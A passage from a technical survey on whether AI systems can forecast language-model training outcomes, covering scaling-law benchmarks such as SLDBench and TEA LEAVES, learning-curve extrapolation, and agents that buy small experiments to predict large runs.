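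Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions about a conversation at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on program code. Benchmark trends also differed between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the earlier runs but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's, where details such as the number of answer choices were different. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a predictable trend in their own setup. A forecasting question should therefore specify the text used to measure loss and the exact test format.

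The precedents give an AI system something to beat. The table compares the largest run that went into each fit with the target.

| Source | Forecast | Largest fitted run, as a share of the target's compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on code | 1/10,000 | Small, no figure given |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's success on programming problems | 1/1,000 | Small, except on the easiest problems |
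| Marin | Largest Delphi model's loss | About 1/300 | 0.2% |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 7-billion model, eight benchmarks | About 1/80 | 3.8 points on average |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 13-billion model, eight benchmarks | About 1/200 | 4.2 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Largest Delphi model on GSM8K, standard law | 1/1,000 | 13 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | The same, with hints | 1/1,000 | Under 3 points |

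Loss forecasts have been close to the actual loss even over large gaps in compute, at least in the cases that developers chose to publish. How well accuracy can be forecast depends much more on the benchmark.

### How AI agents do

SLDBench, which Lin, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2026), tests AI agents on this kind of forecasting. According to Meng and colleagues, whose team includes Lin, the agent receives all the results of the smaller experiments in each of eight scenarios. Each record contains the settings (such as model size, tokens or learning rate), the group (such as an architecture) and the measured result. The agent must write a formula that has the same form for every group, though its coefficients can differ. The examiner then tests the formula on larger runs that the agent has not seen.

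The task doesn't prescribe the formula. An agent may use the one from Hoffmann and colleagues, drop a variable, add an interaction between two variables, or decide that all groups share an exponent. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual result of a hidden run, ŷ is the forecast, and ȳ is the average of the hidden results. A perfect formula scores 1. A formula that does no better than always answering with that average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

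Lin and colleagues also built SLDAgent, an agent specialized for these tasks. It starts with a power law and BFGS, a standard procedure for fitting coefficients, and repeatedly revises both the formula and the program that fits it. Meng and colleagues report that its formulas extrapolated better than the established laws that human researchers had derived for the same tasks. A formula that matches the small runs can still mispredict the target, so it is sensible to set aside the largest visible runs and keep the formula that predicts them best.

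General-purpose agents can also do this kind of work. The main addition in SLDBench v2 is that agents pay for their experiments. Meng and colleagues also ran eight systems on 30 new tasks in the original setting, where all the small results are supplied. Every system, from Claude Opus 5.5 to DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a median R² between 0.72 and 0.75. A standard power law, fitted by a fixed program, had a median of 0.46. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers kept only tasks on which the standard law scored 0.8 or less. It also doesn't include human experts, who would have adapted the formula to each task.

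The agents were far from reliable. About 19% of their runs scored above 0.9, but 11% scored at or below zero or produced no usable score. A developer who asked an agent for one forecast could not easily tell whether it was good, because the score does not take confidence into account. Asking for ranges would show whether the agent can tell its good formulas from its bad ones.

A forecast can also have a high R² and still be too inaccurate to base a decision on. Suppose the typical error is 0.06 nats, about the final gap between configurations A and B. If the hidden runs differ a lot in size, so that their losses have a standard deviation of 0.20 nats, R² is 0.91. If the standard deviation is 0.05 nats, the same errors give an R² of −0.44. An examiner should report the error in nats or percentage points next to R².

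Careful curve fitting alone could earn a good score, so it is unclear how much of this skill is judgment about training. The examiner can check by repeating the tasks with the variables renamed to x₁, x₂ and so on. If the score drops, the system could have lost either the information it needs to apply its expertise or the cues to a result it remembers. The same ambiguity arises when the examiner removes the recipe descriptions from a ranking task.

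### One complete question

The Delphi results on GSM8K make a good question because the standard method fails on them. An examiner could write it as follows.

> The attached files describe a family of language models trained with the same recipe. They cover every run with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, with three seeds per compute budget. For each run, they give the number of parameters and tokens, the learning-rate schedule, the final loss on held-out text, and the percentage of correct answers on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 64 sampled answers per problem. The developers also used this recipe to train a model with 25 billion parameters, using 10²³ FLOP. What percentage of its answers to the same problems is correct? Give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of your forecast. The result is the accuracy of the final checkpoint, before any further training, with the same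 prompt and sampling settings as for the small models. We average over all problems and 64 answers per problem, and round to one decimal place. For each percentile p, written as a fraction, the penalty is p times the shortfall if the result is above your number, and (1 − p) times the excess if it is below. Your score is the average of the five penalties, and lower is better. You may run code but have no access to the internet.

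The recorded result is 25.9%. A system that relied on a standard scaling law would put its middle estimate near 13%. If its five numbers were 6, 10, 13, 16 and 21, the result would fall outside its range and its score would be 4.7. A system that noticed that the small models were all near zero, and therefore gave little evidence about the turning point, might answer 8, 17, 24, 33 and 50. It would get a better score, 1.4, despite its much wider range.

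The question leaves out the family's name, but a model could still recognize it from the sizes and unusual compute budgets, so the question is best suited to models older than the Delphi results. It also reveals that the large run finished, which a developer wouldn't know beforehand. An examiner who asks only about successful runs can't learn whether a system can foresee a failure. For a run that hasn't started, the resolution rule also has to cover what happens if the run stops early or the developers change the recipe during it.

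The examiner can then ask the same question with all runs up to 10²² FLOP in the files. A standard law's forecast is still 12 points too low, so a system will do badly again if it narrows its range around that forecast just because it has more data.

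## Forecasting the rest of a run from its beginning

The early losses of a target run are evidence about how it will end. Developers often have several runs in progress and only enough compute to finish some of them. TEA LEAVES, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from 682 real training runs, tests the forecasts they need to choose which runs to finish. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest. The model stays the same size throughout, so the benchmark doesn't test everything a scaling decision requires, but a good forecast often depends on knowing how a setting affects a run.

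### Extrapolating from the curve alone

A learning curve shows how a model's loss or score changes during training. Researchers have extrapolated such curves since at least the early 1990s, for example to decide how much more data to collect or which runs to stop early. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) notes that leading methods for tuning hyperparameters still drop whichever runs are behind at a given point instead of extrapolating. These methods assume that learning curves mostly don't cross.

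The paper's own method, LC-PFN, is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves to continue partial ones. It gives a range as well as a best guess, which allows a more careful stopping rule. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes a rule that stops a run only when the probability that it will end up worse than the best known result reaches a chosen level. A later network, FT-PFN, also takes hyperparameters into account. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) matched FT-PFN's choices of which runs to continue, using less than a tenth as many parameters.

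A method that uses only the loss curve can go wrong when the settings are unusual. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fitted a formula to a model's loss over 120 billion tokens and checked its predictions at 200 billion. The predictions were close for three learning rates but poor for the fourth, which was far too low. That run's loss had not yet begun to flatten, so the fitted curve kept falling steeply. A forecaster who knew the learning rate was too low could have allowed for this.

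### The runs and the score

TEA LEAVES has 150 runs each from pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning. Another 232 are community runs from Hugging Face, by 184 authors. The forecaster gets the first 20% of the curve, usually as ten averages, along with the configuration, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code. It gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the run. The 20% cutoff comes from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trained a network to continue curves of benchmark accuracy. The network's average error over 66 benchmarks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas.

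One of the pretraining runs is a one-layer Marin model with a loss of 6.787 at the cutoff. The simplest forecast is that the loss will stay there.

| Share of run completed | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 6.20 | 5.89 | 5.70 | 5.50 | 5.42 | 5.28 | 5.22 | 5.14 |
| Error of repeating 6.787 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.65 |

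Repeating the last value has an average error of 1.24. Claude Opus 5's middle estimates had an average error of 0.045, so its skill score is

1 − 0.045 / 1.24 = 0.96.

With only the curve, Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 0.58 and a skill of 0.53.

To combine runs, Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios within each group of runs, then across groups. This stops runs with large losses from dominating, but one excellent forecast can offset a bad one. Suppose the forecast for a second run had twice the error of repeating the last value. The two ratios would be 0.036 and 2, with a geometric mean of 0.27, so the combined skill would be 0.73 even though a developer would have been better off ignoring the second forecast.

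The main score uses only the middle estimates, but the ranges also matter to a developer. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranges were well calibrated on the 308 runs where the researchers checked them, and its 80% ranges contained the final value 80% of the time.

### Smooth losses, noisy rewards and failures

| Type of run | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
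| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Community | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

On pretraining and fine-tuning together, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. So LC-PFN, which gets no information about the experiment, forecasts smooth loss curves about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two kinds of forecaster do well on different runs. On the quarter of runs where LC-PFN did best, GPT-5.6 Sol had 35% more error than LC-PFN and Claude Opus 5 had 71% more. On the other three quarters, they had 24% to 47% less.

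The language models' advantage is largest early in a run. In a test on 100 loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was a little over half of LC-PFN's when both had seen the first 10% of each run. When they had seen the first half, the two were equally accurate. Early accuracy is useful because stopping a run at 10% saves much more compute than stopping it halfway.

Knowing the settings and the description helped most when the beginning of the curve was misleading. Many runs start with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from a low value. In pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible part of the curve, the extra information cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third.

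On fine-tuning runs from a project called Open-R1, the same kind of information made Claude Opus 5's forecasts much worse. These runs go through their data several times, and the loss drops with each new pass. When the prompt stated the number of passes, Claude Opus 5 typically predicted 2.7 times the actual further decline, and its skill on these runs fell from 0.57 to 0.01. For example, one run had a loss of 0.625 at the cutoff and ended at 0.526. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information. Repetition does lower the training loss, but Claude Opus 5 greatly overestimated by how much. GPT-5.6 Sol made a smaller adjustment and predicted 0.529 for the same run.

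Rewards are so noisy that repeating the last value is a fairly good forecast. Claude Opus 5 still reached a skill of 0.43, and 0.33 when it saw only the curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning, scored −0.15 because it kept forecasting improvements that didn't happen.

Researchers who fit formulas to reward curves often avoid the hardest part of this task. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) generally starts its fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted formulas predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used to fit them, but predicted coding and planning results less reliably. A forecaster that sees the first 20% of a run has to predict results at up to about five times that compute.

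The low scores on community runs come mostly from reinforcement learning runs. On those, three of the language models did about as well as repeating the last value, while on the other community runs their error was 36% to 45% lower than that method's. Most of the reinforcement learning runs came from individuals, whose logs tend to be sparse and noisy, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the type of training.

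None of the methods reliably warned of failures. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and matched each with two healthy runs. When given a stretch of the log that ended 2% of the run before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When the stretch ended 10% of the run before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 67% of the time and Claude Opus 5 61%. LC-PFN did no better than chance.

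In a more realistic test, each monitor checked a run up to four times and was allowed false alarms on one healthy run in five. A set of decision trees using statistics of the curve caught 41% of failures, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The trees did best of all the monitors, excluding a simple threshold on a quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures. If one run in ten fails, a developer who stopped every run the trees flagged would stop about 4 of the 10 failing runs in every 100, along with 18 healthy ones.

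### Related runs help more than extra effort

A laboratory can also give the forecaster its records of past runs. Zhao and colleagues assembled a database of 1,726 runs and, for each question, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs whose configurations were most similar to the one in the question. They excluded runs from the same sweep, because these can reveal much of the answer, as the NCPL results showed. The added curves cut the error on loss curves by 39%. Drawing them from a database of only 17 runs cut it by 10%, and using three random runs from the full database cut it by 3%, so the benefit depends on having a similar run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* describes another study in which past records improved predictions.

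Related runs more than doubled the error in 11% to 16% of cases, and requiring a minimum similarity didn't fix this. The benefit of related runs doesn't depend on a language model. FT-PFN received the same three curves along with numerical settings and reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An examiner who supplies related runs should therefore give them to a numerical method too, or the system may get credit for accuracy that comes from the curves alone.

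After about an hour of fine-tuning on 918 public training runs, an open model with 2 billion parameters forecast loss curves as well as Claude Opus 5. Its reward forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value.

Tools made little difference to the forecasts. The researchers let Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work as agents for up to twenty turns with the files and Python, and in one version they added literature and code search. Claude Opus 5 clearly improved only on fine-tuning, by 0.09 with Python and by 0.11 when it also had search. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve at all. The agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single call. In a smaller pilot, most agents fitted a formula to the curve, but none of them changed a forecast after writing it down. Agents and single calls did equally well when the pilot gave them the same related curves.

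### Changes that the visible curve can't show

For their first study of decisions, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 new runs of a 124-million-parameter model for 500 steps each. They combined three learning rates, two lengths for the final phase in which the learning rate falls, and two versions of the code, and ran each combination with six seeds. One version of the code froze the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, from step 150 onwards. The forecaster received only the first 100 steps of each run, before the freeze or the final phase could affect the curve.

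The 36 code-change pairs mentioned under ranking tasks consist of runs that differ only in the freeze. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both ordered all 36 pairs correctly when they compared the two runs directly. On 33 pairs that differed in the length of the final phase, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%, no better than picking whichever run was ahead.

Freezing always raised the final loss, so a system could also have got the perfect score on the 36 freeze pairs by assuming that every described change does harm. The researchers therefore trained another 72 runs in which the described change sometimes helped. Some runs had their embeddings frozen from step 50, and in half of these the code unfroze them at step 150, which lowered the final loss. The table shows how often each method picked the right run, with 18 pairs in each column.

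| Method | Freeze at 150 or no freeze | Unfreeze at 150 or stay frozen | Freeze at 150 or unfreeze at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the run that is ahead | 53% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, curves only | 53% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with settings | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with settings and descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, with settings and descriptions | 100% | 94% | 100% |

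In the last column, the run that was behind at the cutoff always ended up ahead. Both models picked the wrong run every time without the descriptions and the right one every time with them. This is good evidence that they could predict whether the change would help or hurt, even when the curve was misleading. But the study covers only one mechanism, with large effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 nats, and most engineers could probably work out that freezing part of a network early does harm. The study doesn't show whether the models can rank small or unfamiliar changes.

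GPT-5.6 Sol also did better at comparing two runs than at forecasting them one at a time. In the first sweep, when it forecast each run separately with the training script but no description, it predicted on average that freezing would lower the loss by 0.059 nats, but freezing raised the loss by 0.116 nats. When it was given two scripts side by side and asked which run would end with the lower loss, it was right on all 36 pairs.

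A similar gap appeared when models matched settings to curves. The strongest models did this well when they saw complete curves. But when the researchers had them forecast each curve from its first 20% under both settings, and picked the setting whose forecast came closer, the matches were no better than chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw the start of a curve, it mostly extrapolated from that. Swapping the setting moved its forecast by only 5% of the actual gap between the two curves, compared with 57% when it saw no curve. An examiner who wants to know whether a system understands a choice should therefore ask it to compare the options directly.

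### Continuing one run from each sweep

The second study replayed decisions on finished runs. The researchers took six pretraining sweeps from Marin and four from DCLM, with 85 runs in total. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol the first 20% of every run in a sweep and continued only the run with the best forecast. If a sweep has n runs of equal cost and the developer finishes m of them, the compute used, as a share of training all of them, is

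0.2 + 0.8 × m/n.

With 16 runs, continuing one to the end takes 25% of the compute needed to finish them all, and continuing four takes 40%. Regret in the next table is the difference between the lowest final loss among the continued runs and the lowest in the whole sweep, divided by the difference between the sweep's highest and lowest final losses.

| Sweeps | Rule | Runs continued | Average regret | Compute used |
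|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Current leader | One | 4.4% | 29% |
| Marin | Current leaders | A quarter | 0% | 44% |
| Marin | GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast | One | 1.0% | 29% |
| DCLM | Current leader | One | 6.5% | 36% |
| DCLM | Current leaders | Half | 1% or less | 63% |
| DCLM | GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast | One | 0% | 36% |

A developer who wanted to keep regret within 1% of the range would have used 33.5% less compute on the Marin sweeps and 42.6% less on the DCLM sweeps by following GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts instead of continuing the current leaders. These savings depend on the 1% target. If the developer had accepted a regret of 5%, continuing the current leader in each Marin sweep would have been enough, and the forecasts would have saved no compute there.

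The result also depends on which model makes the forecasts. Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Marin pretraining runs (0.80 against 0.75), but continuing the run it ranked first gave a regret of 19.3%. As with forecasts of two recipes, the result depends heavily on whether forecast errors are shared across runs. In a simulation on these sweeps, forecasts with independent errors needed a skill score of about 0.95 before continuing a single run was good enough.

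On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, the forecasts did no better than keeping the current leaders. There is often little to gain, because the run that leads early usually wins. The researchers also asked the models to compare the leader with each of its rivals in 24 pretraining and fine-tuning sweeps, after 6%, 10% and 20% of training. In 51 of these 72 cases, the leader was the eventual winner. A rival clearly overtook the leader in 39 of 603 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 10 of these and Claude Opus 5 predicted 16. Average regret fell from 5.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.7% with Claude Opus 5, but with so few sweeps the improvement could be due to chance.

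Deciding which tasks to give research agents is a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues collected curves of the best score an agent had reached so far on a task. No forecaster could predict a single agent's curve better than by repeating its last value, because agents often go for long periods without progress. But given the first 20% of all the agents' runs on each task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much the typical agent would still improve with a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the best numerical method.

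### A longer run is not a larger model

Someone could forecast every run in TEA LEAVES perfectly and still make a poor scaling decision. In the made-up example with configurations A and B, a perfect forecast from the first 20% of each proxy run would give final losses of 3.00 for A and 3.05 for B. A developer relying on it would choose A, which does worse than B at the target scale. The forecast covers about a fivefold increase in compute, all from training the same model for longer.

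The beginning of a run also can't substitute for a shorter finished run, because its learning rate has not yet decayed. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints from partway through a run have higher loss and lower benchmark scores than finished runs of the same length.

The shape of a loss curve sometimes carries over to larger models. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), models of four sizes, each trained on 80 tokens per parameter, had nearly the same loss curve after rescaling. The researchers fitted a formula for this shape to models with 111 million parameters and used predictions from such fits to extrapolate runs in progress. An examiner could use this idea to build a harder version of TEA LEAVES that gives complete curves for the small models in a sweep but only the first 20% for the largest. Hiding that 20% as well would make the task a forecast across scales.

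TEA LEAVES includes one test in which the forecaster sees no curve. Within each group of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted final losses had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.82 with the actual ones. However, runs in a group can differ in model size and training length, so a system could do fairly well just by expecting larger models and longer runs to reach a lower loss. Such easy differences clearly mattered in another test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used past sweeps to pick the best of several values for one setting. It was right on all 15 questions about depth or model size, but on only 51% of the 45 questions about learning rate.

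## Tasks in which the agent chooses and pays for its experiments

In the ranking and forecasting tasks described so far, the examiner decides which results the system sees. A real scaling decision is harder because the developer starts without results and has to decide which small runs are worth doing and when to stop. If the files for a question contain runs at five sizes, the system doesn't have to work out that it needs several sizes. In the made-up example, an agent that used its whole budget on runs at C = 1 would have missed that configuration B was catching up, however well it could fit curves.

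### Replaying recorded runs

An examiner can test these choices by replaying finished experiments instead of running new training each time a system attempts the task. The examiner lists the experiments with their settings and costs but hides the results. When the agent picks an experiment, a program looks up the recorded result and charges the agent what the run originally cost.

Researchers who automate the design of neural networks have used such lookup tables for years. The first was NAS-Bench-101, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). It contains results for all 423,624 designs in a defined set, each trained three times on a small image-classification task. A search method can look up the results for any design in the set. Nobody could afford a complete table for large language models, so the catalogues for these models contain only the runs that researchers happened to make.

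Replay is also fast enough for training agents. For *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million GPU-hours of recorded experiments, covering architecture, pretraining settings, reinforcement learning settings and data mixtures. The agent sees the best configurations from smaller experiments and then gets one to five tries at the larger scale. Training in this environment cut the average regret of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.247 to 0.035, on a scale where 0 is the best result and 1 the worst. With more than one try, though, the agent gets feedback at the larger scale, which a developer with a single large run doesn't have.

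### How SLDBench v2 works

In SLDBench v2, Meng and colleagues give the agent a catalogue of experiments it can buy. The catalogue lists each experiment's settings, its group (such as an architecture) and its price, which is usually the training compute. The agent can't buy any result at the target scale. It buys a batch of experiments, sees the results, and can fit formulas before buying the next batch. It can repeat this as often as it likes within an hour. It has no internet access, and a signed record lists every purchase.

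When the agent stops buying experiments, it submits a scaling law as a program, under the same rules as in the original SLDBench. A separate program then calculates the law's R² on hidden runs at a larger scale than any in the catalogue. Each task also has a version that gives the agent every result in the catalogue at the start. Both versions use the same hidden runs, so their scores are directly comparable.

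Meng and colleagues began with 127 scenarios from public papers, code repositories and training logs, but choosing experiments would have been trivial in many of them. They kept the 60 that had at least 40 experiments for sale and at least eight different prices, with the most expensive experiment costing at least 20 times as much as the cheapest. Where the prices of the hidden runs were known, the typical hidden run also had to cost more than the typical run for sale. They then fitted a standard power law to all the purchasable results in each scenario and kept the 30 scenarios where its R² was at most 0.8.

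The 30 tasks aren't independent, since 12 come from one collection of results and five from another. The tasks cover vision and protein models as well as language models.

The benchmark reports accuracy and cost separately. The cost is

ρ = price of the purchased experiments / price of the whole catalogue.

Meng and colleagues don't combine error and compute into one score because any exchange rate between them would reflect one developer's priorities. They also set no compute budget, and the instructions state only that the agent's compute use will appear next to its accuracy. If the agent stops after using 4% of the compute needed to run the whole catalogue, it may have misjudged how much evidence it needed, or it may have assumed that the examiner wanted it to use little compute. An examiner could remove this ambiguity by setting a compute budget and scoring only accuracy.

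### A task with 22 groups

In task T22, the agent has to predict the error of models that learn from images and their captions. The error is measured on ADE20K, a test in which a model labels every pixel of an image. The 22 groups combine 11 architectures with two training methods, CLIP and MaMMUT. The catalogue has 173 runs, and the most expensive costs about 15,000 times as much as the cheapest. The 58 hidden runs use between 0.64 and 3.07 billion training examples, while no run for sale uses more than 0.64 billion.

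A natural formula for each group is

error = E + A × D^(−α),

where D is the number of training examples. It has three unknowns, so an agent needs at least three runs in a group to estimate them, and runs with a larger D cost more. A cheaper approach is to buy many runs in a few groups, estimate α there, and assume that it is the same everywhere. Two runs in each remaining group are then enough to calculate E and A.

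DeepSeek V4 Pro took the cheaper approach in one attempt. It bought all eight runs in each of four inexpensive groups and settled on α = 0.05. In 14 other groups it bought only the two smallest runs, with 1.28 and 3.07 million examples. In total it bought 78 runs for 4.4% of the catalogue's price. Its R² was −10.8, far worse than always predicting the average of the hidden results.

The problem was that the agent used two small runs to predict error at up to 1,000 times as many examples. With α = 0.05, the formula's total drop in error between 1.28 million and 3.07 billion examples is 7.5 times the drop between the two purchased runs, so any noise in that smaller drop is also multiplied by 7.5. A curve with α = 0.3 can pass through the same two runs, but it predicts a total drop only 3.9 times as large. The agent had bought no runs in these groups that could distinguish the two curves.

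The 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. In the worst group, the typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 in the four groups where the agent had bought everything. The assumption held in one of the 14, where the typical error was 0.01. Meng and colleagues point out that a few larger runs in these groups could have tested whether the exponent carried over.

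### How eight agent systems did

Each system attempted every task three times with all the results supplied and three times with results it had to buy. In the table, a run counts as failed if its R² was zero or below, or if it had no usable score.

| System | Median R², results supplied | Median R², results bought | Median share of catalogue price spent | Failed runs, supplied | Failed runs, bought |
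|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4% | 3% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 18% | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 0.54 | 22% | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.40 | 5% | 8% | 34% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.74 | 0.35 | 3% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | 8% | 14% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 18% | 16% | 36% |

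The systems were almost equally accurate when they were given the results, but their median scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 when they had to buy them. Across all systems, the share of failed runs rose from 11.4% to 31.7%, and the share with an R² above 0.5 fell from 72% to 46%.

Systems' ranks when they were given the results had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with their ranks when they had to spend a budget to get them. Gemini 3.8 Flash was first in one setting and seventh in the other. The low correlation is only weak evidence that fitting curves and choosing experiments are unrelated skills, because the ranking with results supplied depends on differences of at most 0.03 and is probably mostly noise. But it does show that a test that supplies all the results can't identify which of these systems would choose experiments well.

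The loss comes from which results the agents bought, and difficulty with the purchasing tool doesn't seem to be the cause. Meng and colleagues checked the tool's effect using 67 runs in which an agent bought the entire catalogue, and so had the same data as when the results were supplied. The buying run did better in 39% of these cases, the run with supplied results did better in 30%, and the rest were practically tied. The agents chose for themselves when to buy everything, so these cases aren't a random sample.

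The agents' results also varied between attempts at the same task. Depending on the system, between 20% and 47% of tasks had at least one attempt with a positive R² and another with a negative one. If we take the best of three attempts on each task, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median R² rises from 0.54 to 0.76, about the same as its best-of-three median with everything supplied. So it often found a good set of experiments at least once. A developer couldn't benefit from this directly, because identifying the best attempt requires the result of the large run.

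### Why cheap experiments were often not enough

All eight systems preferred cheap experiments. Hy4-Preview, the most extreme, typically bought 40% of the experiments for 3% of the total price. The agents usually started, sensibly, with the cheaper runs in each group and moved to more expensive ones later, but many stopped before they had seen the conditions that mattered. In one task about learning rates and batch sizes, Hy4-Preview bought 51 results, 30 of them at a batch size of 2. It never bought a run that combined a learning rate of 0.0001 with a batch size of 64 or 128, although both combinations were for sale and appeared among the hidden runs. Its R² on this task was −83.

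Systems that spent less tended to have a larger increase in failures (a rank correlation of −0.83 across the eight), but spending more helps only if the extra results give the agent new information. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median R² while spending only 4% of the catalogue's price. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash spent almost the same median share, about 18%, but their median R² values were 0.56 and 0.24.

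Comparing simple purchase rules shows more clearly what makes a set of experiments useful. Meng and colleagues tested four rules that choose experiments without using any results, then fitted the same standard power law to the experiments each rule bought. The first rule buys the cheapest experiments first, and the second buys at random. The third cycles through the groups, buying the next-cheapest experiment from each. The fourth also cycles through the groups but spreads its purchases across each group's price range, starting with the cheapest and the most expensive. The table gives the median R² over the 30 tasks.

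| Share of catalogue price | Cheapest first | Random | Cheapest in each group | Spread over each group's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.811 | −0.082 | −1.456 | −0.005 |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.085 | −0.044 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.272 | 0.360 | 0.138 | 0.323 |
| 100% | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Buying the cheapest experiments in every group is the worst rule at every budget below 100%. A group's cheapest runs are usually close together in scale, so they reveal little about the shape of its curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the same mistake on T22. At a 2% budget, spreading purchases within each group raises the median from −1.456 to −0.005, which is still no better than predicting the average.

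The four best agents beat every rule, and even the standard law fitted to the full catalogue. This doesn't show that they chose experiments well, because they could also choose a better formula, and the standard law does poorly on these 30 tasks.

### An algorithm for choosing experiments

SL², which Li and colleagues introduced in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, is a stronger reference than these four rules. It receives the form of the scaling law, a list of possible experiments with their prices, and the large runs to predict. Unlike the four rules, it uses the results it already has to choose the next experiment.

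SL² starts with some of the cheapest experiments, about 2.5 for each coefficient in the law. After fitting several curves to these results, it measures its uncertainty about the target by their margins of error and their disagreement, as described under forecasting. For every experiment it hasn't bought, it estimates how much the result would reduce this uncertainty, and it buys the one with the highest value of

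expected reduction in uncertainty at the target / price^0.4.

It then refits the law and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

For example, the three fitted curves for configuration A in the forecasting section all give 3.00 at C = 1, so another run there can't distinguish them. They differ by up to 0.05 nats at C = 10 and up to 0.10 at C = 100. The run at C = 100 uses ten times as much compute as the one at C = 10, but because of the 0.4 exponent, the algorithm divides its value by a number only about 2.5 times as large. The exponent therefore keeps the algorithm from always preferring small runs.

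Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight tasks. The next table shows the average R² across the tasks after each method had spent 10% of the total price (50% in two tasks where prices varied little).

| Experiments used for the fit | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Chosen by SL² | 0.79 |
| Chosen to reduce the margin of error around the best curve only | 0.77 |
| All of them | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.34 |
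| Cheapest first | 0.29 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing experiments for what they reveal about the target. Considering several curves instead of one added little on average, though it helped more in some cases at lower budgets. SL² also did better than a fit to all the data. If the formula is slightly wrong, many small runs can pull the fit towards a curve that matches them well but misses the large runs. Avoiding cheap runs wasn't enough by itself. A fit to the more expensive half of the experiments averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for the cheaper half.

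These scores aren't comparable with those of the eight agent systems, which worked on different tasks and had to find the formula themselves. SL² can fail if the formula it is given is badly wrong, for example because performance changes abruptly at a scale none of the small runs reach.

An examiner could still use SL² to find out why an agent failed, by having it choose experiments for the agent's own formula on the same budget. If the forecast becomes much better, the agent probably chose the wrong experiments. If it stays bad, the formula is more likely the problem.

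### Splitting a compute budget in live training

Lyu and colleagues tested a similar choice without replay, on five language-model pretraining tasks from MLS-Bench. In the standard version, the agent invents a method and can test it in three full training runs of a 345-million-parameter model. In the new version, the agent can divide the compute of the first two runs among up to 20 tests, choosing a model size of 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters and a number of tokens for each. With the usual number of tokens, about 13 runs of the smallest model use as much compute as two full runs.

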